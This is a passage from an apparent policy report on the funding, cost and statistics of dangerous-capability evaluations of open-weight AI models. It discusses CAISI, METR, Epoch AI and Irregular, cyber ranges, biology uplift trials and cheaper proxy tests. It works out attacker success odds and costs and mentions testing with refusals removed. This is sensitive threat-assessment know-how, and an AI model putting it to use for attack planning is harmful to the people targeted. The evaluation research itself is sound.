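Around the time of the first dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised on 12 October. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

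A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would maintain American leadership in the technology.

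Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could change or hold back findings to please the technology industry. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. A White House office may get a $27 million request through Congress more easily, and it may also have more reason to avoid publishing a bad result about an American company.

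The public record does not show that the White House stopped the reports. CAISI had stopped publishing by August, before the reported plan to move its officials but after Lutnick's invitation in April. Losing two directors within a few months could also explain some of the delay.

### A tester with a side to take

NIST justifies the extra money for CAISI by saying it will speed up American innovation, spread American AI around the world and help the United States dominate foreign competitors. The $5 million for research and published evaluations is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". UK AISI also depends on a government department, but the DSIT plan describes its funding only as money to continue its present work.

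These aims give CAISI a reason to test Chinese open-weight models. They also give it a conflict of interest, because finding that such a model is safe and nearly as good as an American one would not support the policy.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes how well the model resisted attempts to take control of it. A report written only to embarrass Z.ai would probably have left that out, so this is some evidence that the staff have reported what they found.

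The choice of models and the decision to publish are harder to check. If CAISI tested ten models and published only the four results that suited the administration, each report could be accurate while the set misled readers. Outsiders could notice missing reports more easily if CAISI announced in advance which models it would test.

Joint work with UK AISI offers some protection against misleading summaries, because a second government has the results and can object. A university or another government that doubts CAISI's findings can also repeat the tests on the same weights, if it can pay for them.

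## What foundations, universities and companies pay for

Some nonprofit evaluators have more money than CAISI. METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is seven times what CAISI can spend in a year, although METR's donors may pay the money over several years. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Neither organization lists testing open-weight models among the purposes of this money.

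### Who funds the nonprofits

Donors pay for almost all of METR's work. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, in which philanthropists jointly fund projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of METR's income.

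METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that these employees used to be allowed to donate if they were not senior decision-makers and if such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The current rules make METR's results easier to trust, but they also mean that somebody else would have to pay if Moonshot or Z.ai wanted METR to test a model.

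Epoch AI works for developers and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It charges at least as much as industry consultants so that clients cover the cost of their projects and any profit funds public research. It prefers projects it can publish and seeks full editorial control over what it publishes.

Epoch AI also built its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with OpenAI's money. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had not been clear enough about OpenAI's role. Developers can fund tests that would otherwise be hard to pay for, but their funding can also make outsiders doubt the tests.

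Most of Epoch AI's donations come from Coefficient Giving, which has given about $47.8 million since 2022. That is 96% of the total value of gifts with disclosed amounts on Epoch AI's public list, which covers gifts of $70,000 or more. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI evaluation, Epoch AI would struggle to replace the money.

Less is public about SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss on biology. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a $548,000 grant to SecureBio for general support in the second half of 2023. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave the money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That could pay the participants in five uplift studies like the earlier $100,000 example, but SecureBio would need more for laboratories and staff.

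### What Coefficient Giving asked for

Grants for evaluation often pay for building tests, with no provision for running them on each new model. In its call for proposals on capability evaluations, with a first deadline of 1 April 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for projects in three areas:

1. Harder benchmarks that test AI agents for capabilities relevant to global catastrophes.
2. Research on how to run evaluations, interpret them and predict future capabilities.
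3. Better ways to give outside evaluators secure access to models.

It expected to give most projects between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. Universities, nonprofits and companies could all apply, though companies had to meet a higher standard.

The benchmarks had to be difficult, and Open Philanthropy expected them to need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. It wanted a high score to be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. For cyberattacks, it was particularly interested in tests that cover a whole attack and compare the model with specific kinds of attacker.

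An open-weight evaluator could use all of this. The second area also included research on how much fine-tuning and better scaffolds improve a model, which is directly relevant to worst-case testing. The third area is less useful, because anyone can already download the weights. Biology was not among the capabilities that most interested Open Philanthropy, but applicants could propose it if they explained how the capability might lead to a catastrophe.

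An earlier call, in November 2023, produced benchmarks that testers used on unreleased models. Open Philanthropy cites the biology research benchmark LAB-Bench and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench as examples of tests that the British and American institutes ran on two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The same benchmarks can test open-weight models if somebody pays for the runs.

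Open Philanthropy later paused the 2023 call. It does not appear to have published a list of the projects funded by the 2025 call, so its spending on each area is hard to determine. The best available figure is for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* repeats an estimate from the forum LessWrong that Open Philanthropy gave $28 million to technical AI safety that year, with 68% of it, or about $19 million, going to evaluations and benchmarks. The estimate is second-hand and does not separate spending on building tests from spending on running them.

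University researchers can test many models on a small grant if they use APIs. The smallest typical grant, $200,000, would pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 comparison five times, but for only about two modest cyber evaluations of a large open-weight model on rented hardware, at $98,000 to $119,000 each.

### What free tokens cover

Developers of closed models give evaluators free tokens, which makes those models cheaper to test. METR has received tokens from companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

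The tokens presumably work only on each company's own service, so they would not cover renting chips to run Kimi K3 or paying another company to host it. Amazon may be an exception for its own open-weight model, Ergo.

Free tokens can still cover some parts of an open-weight evaluation. A closed model can grade answers, search for attacks or help engineers write the test software, and the evaluator can also run closed models for comparison. At UK AISI's prices, running a closed model for 535 attempts at short cyber tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $6,200, all of which free tokens could cover. The evaluator would still have to pay $14,600 a week for eight B300s, as well as for the fine-tuning.

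In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a more flexible kind of support, a $600,000 compute budget. Tokens for the short cyber tasks and cyber range in the modest evaluation cost $18,000 to $31,000 per model, so the grant could cover this cost for 19 to 33 open-weight models. Epoch AI probably has to spend much of the grant on other work, including tests of closed models.

### When METR last measured an open-weight model

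METR last added an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, to its public log on 19 November 2025. The log is part of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives each model's time horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%.

METR had tested open-weight models regularly until then. In 2025 it added DeepSeek-R1 in March, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, and gpt-oss-120b in August. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as the best models of late 2024. It also reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss and recommended changes, which takes much less work than running the tests.

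The last eight models METR added to the log, between December 2025 and May 2026, were all closed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports newer measurements of public models, so the log alone is not enough to tell whether METR has tested an open-weight model since May.

METR has not given a specific reason for the gap. It says in general that it has limited capacity, may skip releases, and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Its mission is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. A model that trails the leading models by several months is less useful for that than a company's newest internal model.

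METR's recent work fits this explanation. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR spent the spring studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It has since evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and tested how well OpenAI monitors its agents.

Open-weight models also take extra work to set up. METR keeps its tasks private, so it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and agrees not to keep any data. METR could also protect its tasks by running the model on rented machines, but that would cost more. After choosing a host, METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Several people check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

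The tokens would probably cost less than $10,000, since UK AISI paid an average of $10 per run for its cyber tasks and open-weight models tend to be cheaper. Two specialists working for two weeks at Bowley's rates would add $20,000 to $30,400. On these assumptions, 1% of the $71 million would pay for about twenty such evaluations. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR's staff have limited time, and each evaluation of an open-weight model takes some of it from work that they and METR's donors may value more.

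METR could still use its existing tasks to measure many open-weight models, since the weaker ones should fall within the range those tasks cover. It warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. This makes it hard to measure the strongest closed models and probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind them.

### What outsiders lose without the data

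METR's results are valuable to people who could not afford to produce them. A forum user, louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, used METR's older data to compare Chinese models with American ones released at around the same time. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is:

> r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

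A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. By this method, the Chinese models performed about as well with two attempts as the best American models did with one, and still cost less.

The comparison probably overstates how much retrying helps. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so extra attempts would make no difference on those tasks. An attacker would also need to tell which attempt had worked, though in a cyberattack this is often obvious.

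The analysis had to use old data because METR's newer data contained no Chinese models. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, raising the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and measured 14 models again (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so it will pay to repeat its tests for at least some models. But nobody can compare Kimi K2 Thinking directly with the newer closed models until METR or someone else runs it on the new tasks.

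### Epoch AI's work with GLM-5.3

Epoch AI studies open-weight models specifically, mostly how far they trail closed models, how they are trained and what hardware they need. It has tracked the gap on tests of harmless tasks such as furniture assembly, where open-weight models were about seven months behind. Two of its recent publications, both from October 2026, are about cyberattacks.

In one study, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox fixes into attacks. The results cost about $1,000 for each of six releases, or about $6,000 in total. One of Bowley's consultants would work only five to eight hours for $1,000.

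The price per result probably leaves out most of the labour. The report has six authors. If each spent one week on it, their time would cost $30,000 to $45,600 at Bowley's rates, at least five times the $6,000. Epoch AI has not named a sponsor for the project, so donors probably paid for it through general support.

GLM-5.3 was an obvious model to choose. When Z.ai released it in August, the company said GLM-5.3 ranked third on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai had tested, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. An independent test of such a well-publicised model is likely to attract readers, and the result matters to anyone who uses a web browser.

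Anthropic, a closed developer, had run a similar test on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that it could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. Its results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI counted browser releases.

### What commercial testers do

The security company Irregular has tested both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. For Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tasks:

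- Atomic Tasks test specific technical skills. Kimi K3 solved several, including some that involved breaking into more than one machine.
- CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with many stages. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve one. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage but never a whole task.
- FrontierCyber asks the model to find flaws in real software. Kimi K3 made progress but solved nothing.

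No publicly evaluated model had solved a CyScenarioBench task by the end of 2025. Closed models started solving them in early 2026, so Kimi K3 was probably a few months behind. This independent estimate is consistent with the lag that UK AISI and Epoch AI found using other tests.

Irregular does not give a success rate, a token budget or the number of attempts. One success in two attempts would mean something very different from one in two hundred. Other evaluators can download Kimi K3, but they cannot tell how much effort it would take to match the result.

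It also doesn't name a client or give a price. Renting eight B300s for two weeks would cost about $29,000, and two specialists would add $20,000 to $30,400, for a total of $49,000 to $60,000. That excludes the cost of creating the tasks, which Irregular can spread over many customers. A client may have paid for the assessment, or Irregular may have funded it to show potential customers what it can do.

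Companies pay outsiders to test AI, but usually to learn about their own products. Epoch AI's client list includes Google DeepMind, which hired it to test a mathematics system, and the software company Blitzy, which hired it to run software-engineering evaluations. No dangerous-capability evaluation of another developer's open-weight model appears on the list. Commercial testers may do such evaluations privately, but then the public wouldn't be warned about any dangers they found.

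### The models and tests that get left out

These payers mostly choose well-known models. CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular have all tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Some overlap is useful because organisations can check each other's findings, but the public would probably learn less from a fourth cyber evaluation of Kimi K3 than from a first evaluation of a lesser-known model.

Testing an obscure model costs about as much as testing a famous one of the same size. A $50,000 evaluation of a model with 3 million downloads a month, about as many as gpt-oss-120b had, would cost less than two cents per monthly download. For a model with 3,000 monthly downloads, it would cost about $17 per download. A donor who wants to inform as many people as possible will choose the popular model, even though a single skilled attacker could do great harm with the obscure one.

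Specialisation also leaves gaps. The company Irregular tests models' cyberattack capabilities because that is its business, and METR concentrates on autonomous agents. If a new open-weight model is unusually good at biology, neither is likely to discover this. SecureBio has the expertise, but its best-known test of an open-weight model took place because OpenAI chose to have gpt-oss tested.

Repeat tests are harder to fund than first tests. The weights of an open model stay the same, but people keep finding better ways to use them, so a model that failed a cyber range in July might pass in December with a better scaffold. Open Philanthropy asked in its 2025 call what kinds of improvement should lead evaluators to test a released model again. Even with a good answer, somebody would have to keep money and staff available to test models that no longer attract attention. A second failure would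 also make a dull publication, so an organisation that prefers publishable work has little reason to repeat the test.

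## Replacing expensive tests with cheaper ones

An evaluator without the money or staff for a full evaluation can run a proxy evaluation, a cheaper test used in its place. Proxies are good at showing which of two models is stronger but much worse at showing that a model is safe to release, because they usually save money by leaving out the hardest tasks or by making too few attempts to catch a rare success.

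The possible saving depends on the kind of test. Hugging Face compared how far researchers had managed to shrink different tests while keeping the models in nearly the same order:

| Kind of test | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Question sets | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent tasks | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Tests that involve training models | Almost none |

### Asking fewer questions

Evaluators can cut most of the questions from a question set because a small share of them often accounts for the differences between models. Researchers who reanalysed HELM, the $100,000 evaluation of 30 models, found that 0.5 to 1% of the computing would have produced almost the same ranking. The tinyBenchmarks project cut the general-knowledge exam MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores with an error of about 2%. The Flash-HELM method gives every model a short test, then tests only the leading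 models thoroughly.

An error of 2% matters when models have similar scores. GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other on GPQA Diamond, so a shortened version could easily rank them in the wrong order. Shortening benchmarks also does little to reduce the cost of the modest cyber evaluation priced earlier, where the money goes on staff and agent tasks.

### Estimating ability from a few tasks

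tinyBenchmarks relies on item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. The basic formula is:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

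Suppose a new model attempts three tasks whose difficulties are known from earlier models, and the parameter *a* is set to 1. The model solves the two easier tasks and fails the hardest. The table shows how likely each result would be at three levels of ability.

| Task difficulty | Result | Chance of success if θ = 0 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Solved | 73% | 88% | 95% |
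| 0 | Solved | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | Failed | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Chance of all three results | | 32% | 47% | 42% |

The results fit θ = 1 better than 0 or 2, and the best estimate is about 1.2. The evaluator can then predict performance on a task the model never attempted. For a task of difficulty 3, the formula gives a 15% chance of success. But because three tasks are very little evidence, the 95% range for θ runs from about −1.6 to 4.1, and the chance of success on the harder task could be anywhere from 1% to 75%.

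More tasks would narrow that range, especially tasks that the model solves about half the time. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard add almost no information about the model's ability, because their results are nearly certain in advance.

### How CAISI uses the method

CAISI uses the simplest version of the formula, in which a is the same for every task. It then converts ability into points, where 400 more points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A model with a 10% chance of success has odds of 1 to 9. With 400 more points, its odds would be 10 to 9, which is a 53% chance.

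In April, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 ± 28 points and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI also used the method to fill in a missing result. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 hacking exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI estimated that it would have solved 32% of the full set. CAISI marked the figure as imputed but did not say how many exercises the model had attempted. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave a margin of error for every score in the results table except this one.

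An imputed score is reasonable for comparing models but poor for finding dangerous capabilities, because it assumes that the model will do as well on the missing tasks as its general ability predicts. If DeepSeek V4 Pro were unusually good at one kind of attack, and CAISI had left out the exercises that required it, the estimate would not reveal this.

UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for cyber ability than any other model in their comparison, because they estimated it from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. On a pass-or-fail test, a score of 32% has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way with 41 tasks and about 5 points with 285. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so its margin is different. Its tasks also all involve attacking the same piece of software.

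Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench also did not predict its performance on a cyber range. The most serious result on the benchmark is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The range tests a different mix of skills, so the results do not contradict each other. But an evaluator who had run only the benchmark could easily have concluded that Kimi K3 was unable to carry out a complete attack.

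### Running fewer agent tasks

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks, and each task takes a long run. The best-tested method, from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since those best distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. Testing one agent on the six benchmarks with cost data would be about $450 cheaper at median prices.

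Ndzomga tested the method on agents that had not been used to choose the tasks, including agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Across these tests, the best selection method for each benchmark produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. In the worst case, 90% of pairs of agents were in the correct order.

The short tests were much worse at predicting the scores themselves. They explained 90% of the variation in full scores under the easiest check, 65% when the scaffold was new, and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the predictions for new scaffolds were worse than guessing the average score.

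Model rankings can also depend on the scaffold, even when the evaluator runs every task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce scientific papers, but only 0.15 on the same web-browsing tasks. Ndzomga's short test can reproduce the full test's ranking, but that ranking may still change with another scaffold.

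Evaluators can't save money on a new benchmark immediately, because several agents must first complete all of the tasks to show which ones are useful. Ndzomga estimates that choosing those tasks reliably takes results from five to ten agents, and that the choice becomes stable at around fifteen. Benchmarks also need enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four out of 65. Evaluators can share the starting cost if they publish each agent's result on each task, but most benchmarks report only overall scores.

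Evaluators can cut almost nothing from tests that involve training models. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, and dropping some of those runs would change what the test measures. Shortening the training in worst-case fine-tuning would also change the test, because it would simulate a weaker attacker.

### Why a ranking does not show that a model is safe

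Ranking models by ability doesn't show whether any of them has reached a danger threshold, which is a fixed level of ability. Suppose three models would complete a simulated attack in 1%, 5% and 20% of attempts, and their successors would do so in 20%, 50% and 80%. The ranking is the same in both generations, but all three successors are at least as dangerous as the most capable earlier model.

Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute ability. The method also discards the tasks that matter most for detecting dangerous capabilities. It drops a task that only 5% of earlier agents could solve, even though a new model's success on it might be the clearest warning available. Keeping only the hardest tasks produced by far the worst rankings of any method Ndzomga tried, because most agents fail them all. A safety evaluator therefore needs tasks of medium difficulty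 to estimate ability and hard ones to look for a breakthrough.

A ranking can still support a safety claim if the evaluator knows where the safety threshold falls within it. If a model ranks well below another in dangerous capability, and the other has passed a thorough test, the first will probably pass too. OpenAI used a version of this argument when it compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. The gap must be clear, because any two models that a short test puts in the wrong order are likely to be close in capability.

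### Making fewer attempts

Cutting the number of attempts saves money in direct proportion, but it makes a rare success easy to miss. If a model succeeds one time in ten, the chance that it fails every attempt is:

> 0.9³ = 73% for three attempts
>
> 0.9¹⁰ = 35% for ten attempts

If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have missed the complete attack about three times in four. An evaluator who repeated all ten attempts would still miss it more than a third of the time. The true rate is uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with anything from 0.3% to 45%.

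| True success rate | Chance of seeing no success in 3 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The top row roughly matches the best closed models in the joint test, which completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts. Three attempts would usually be enough to detect an ability that strong. Open-weight models that trail the leaders are more likely to be in the lower rows, so evaluators should cut fewer attempts when testing them.

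An evaluator needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true success rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. At $46 to $85 per attempt on the cyber range, 29 attempts would cost about $1,300 to $2,500, and 299 would cost about $14,000 to $25,000. The evaluator can stop at the first success, which makes a dangerous model cheaper to test. With a true success rate of 10% and a limit of 29 attempts, the evaluator would make between nine and ten attempts on average.

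### Forecasting many attempts from a few

An attacker may be able to make a thousand attempts when the evaluator can afford only ten. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that if the model has never succeeded in the evaluator's tests, the standard estimate of its chance of success over many attempts is zero, even though the true chance may be higher.

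In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast these results by fitting a curve to how success rates vary across the whole set of tasks. They then used the curve to calculate how many tasks the model would solve with more attempts. They also moved attempts from easy tasks to the hardest ones, because easy tasks give little information about rare successes. Their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

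The forecast assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the next attempt.

Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that with a fixed number of attempts per task, the counts of successes do not generally determine how the model would do with more attempts, even if more tasks are added. Two sets of tasks can produce the same results over 16 attempts and very different results over 1,000.

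For example, if a model has failed a task 16 times, its success rate might be zero or it might be 0.2%. A model with a 0.2% rate would fail all 16 attempts 97% of the time, so 16 attempts are hardly enough to tell the two rates apart. Over 1,000 attempts, however, that model would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model with a zero rate would never succeed.

Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty with real data on mathematics and programming problems. They used 16 attempts per problem to calculate the range of possible values for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The highest value was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the benchmark. With 64 attempts per problem, the range sometimes narrowed almost to a single value.

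They also give a simple rule for bounding how many tasks a model would still fail if given more attempts. If it fails all ten attempts on 60% of tasks, it would still fail between 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) and 60% of tasks after 100 attempts. That range ignores the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks. A forecast from a fitted curve may be close to the truth, but the report should state that the curve is an assumption.

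### Setting a smaller token limit

An evaluator can use one set of long runs to work out the score at every smaller token limit, by checking how many tokens each success took. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used this method in a testing exercise with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. One model often ran out of tokens on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but a larger limit barely improved its score, apparently because it used the extra tokens without making progress.

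Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that more tokens would help. A flat score up to 5 million tokens does not prove that the model has reached its limit either, since a model needed more than 10 million to solve some of UK AISI's cyber tasks. The method also cannot predict the results of longer runs from shorter ones, because short runs do not show what would have happened later.

METR considers a score at one fixed level of spending sufficient for most purposes if performance reliably levels off early. Otherwise, evaluators need to report how the score changes with spending. METR also warns that a long run cut off early may give a different result from a run in which the agent knew its budget was small, because an agent that knows this might plan its work differently.

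UK AISI does not yet know whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones. It is developing forecasting methods and trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops letting a model solve harder tasks. Until those methods exist, a practical compromise is to use a small compute limit for most tasks and a large one for a few of the hardest. If the model solves additional tasks under the large limit, the small one was too low.

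### Using questions in place of laboratory work

Cheaper tests could save the most money in biology, where questions cost a few dollars and a laboratory trial can cost millions. But biology is also where the results of cheap and expensive tests have differed most clearly. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

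Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

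Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. They also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish.

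Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

The results were very different for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on most of the benchmarks that had an expert comparison. A question set would have predicted this result well but greatly overestimated how much the same generation of models helped in the laboratory.

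Lack of hands-on skill was only part of the reason. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. The models' good scores on expert questions had therefore hidden mistakes that mattered in practice. The analysis also found that newer models gave more accurate advice.

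This limits how long anyone can rely on the trial. Current open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are probably well ahead of the mid-2025 models the participants used. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly against treating inexperience as protection, because they think the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial's clearest gain was in one such skill, growing cells.

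Repeating the trial for each new model would cost about $1.2 million per model, before any laboratory costs. That is the pay for 153 people to attend 39 four-hour sessions, almost 24,000 hours in total, at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. A trial of that size would still be too small to reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 320 people in each group, and their pay alone would come to about $5 million.

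A doubling might still matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. The 2025 trial probably rules out a fivefold improvement on a typical task with the models of that time, but not with current ones.

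A model that scores poorly on biology questions, even with its refusals removed and access to a browser, is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work. A high score is weaker evidence that it could. After a high score, a sensible next test is to give the model the practical problems that participants faced in the trial and have experts check its advice. This costs far less than another trial and would catch errors that standard questions miss, but it would not show whether novices could follow the advice.

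### Reasoning from a similar model

The cheapest substitute is to skip the expensive test and assume that a model would do as well as a similar one that has already been tested. This works best when the model is a compressed copy of the tested one, since a short check can show whether compression changed its scores, but it is much riskier for a new model.

The choice of benchmarks can change which older model a new one appears to match. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI, which had chosen its benchmarks in advance, found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, from eight months earlier. An evaluator who used an older model's test results instead of testing V4 Pro would have chosen a very different model depending on which comparison they trusted.

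Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Knowing that a new model is stronger overall is therefore not enough to predict which tasks it will solve.

One open-weight model's results can fail to predict the next one's, even a month later. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June, reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 in July. An evaluator who assumed that the new model would perform like GLM-5.2 would have missed the one time Kimi K3 completed the attack.

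### A staged procedure

An evaluator can use these substitutes to decide which models need the expensive tests:

1. Before testing, write down the dangerous result, the attacker who might try to achieve it and the lowest success rate that would matter.
2. Remove the model's refusals and run a cheap screen that includes both medium and very hard tasks.
3. Estimate the model's ability and add a margin for error.
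4. Run the expensive test unless the model is still clearly below the danger level after adding the margin.
5. Publish the results along with a list of the tests that were not run.

The screen for cyberattack could be one attempt at each of 107 short tasks, each limited to 2.5 million tokens, with a higher limit for the hardest few. Two days on eight B300s and a week of one specialist's time would cost about $9,000 to $12,000. A smaller model would need less hardware.

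The margin has to cover statistical error and the improvements an attacker could make. Suppose the weakest model known to complete a cyber range succeeds in 10% of attempts and scores 1,000 points on CAISI's scale. A model 400 points lower would succeed in about 1.1% of attempts, if the formula holds for a task that long. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts with the lower-scoring model would have a 67% chance of at least one success, at a total cost of $4,600 to $8,500.

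An evaluator who wanted to rule out a success rate much above 1% might therefore require a gap of 650 points, made up of a base of 400, 50 for statistical error, and 200 for better tools and fine-tuning. The 200 is a guess, and evaluators should replace it with the largest improvement they have seen in models that went through both kinds of test. Only a model that scored below 350 could then skip the range. The 650-point gap is larger than the 511 points that separated GPT-5.4 mini from GPT-5.5 in April, so a strong open-weight model would almost never qualify.

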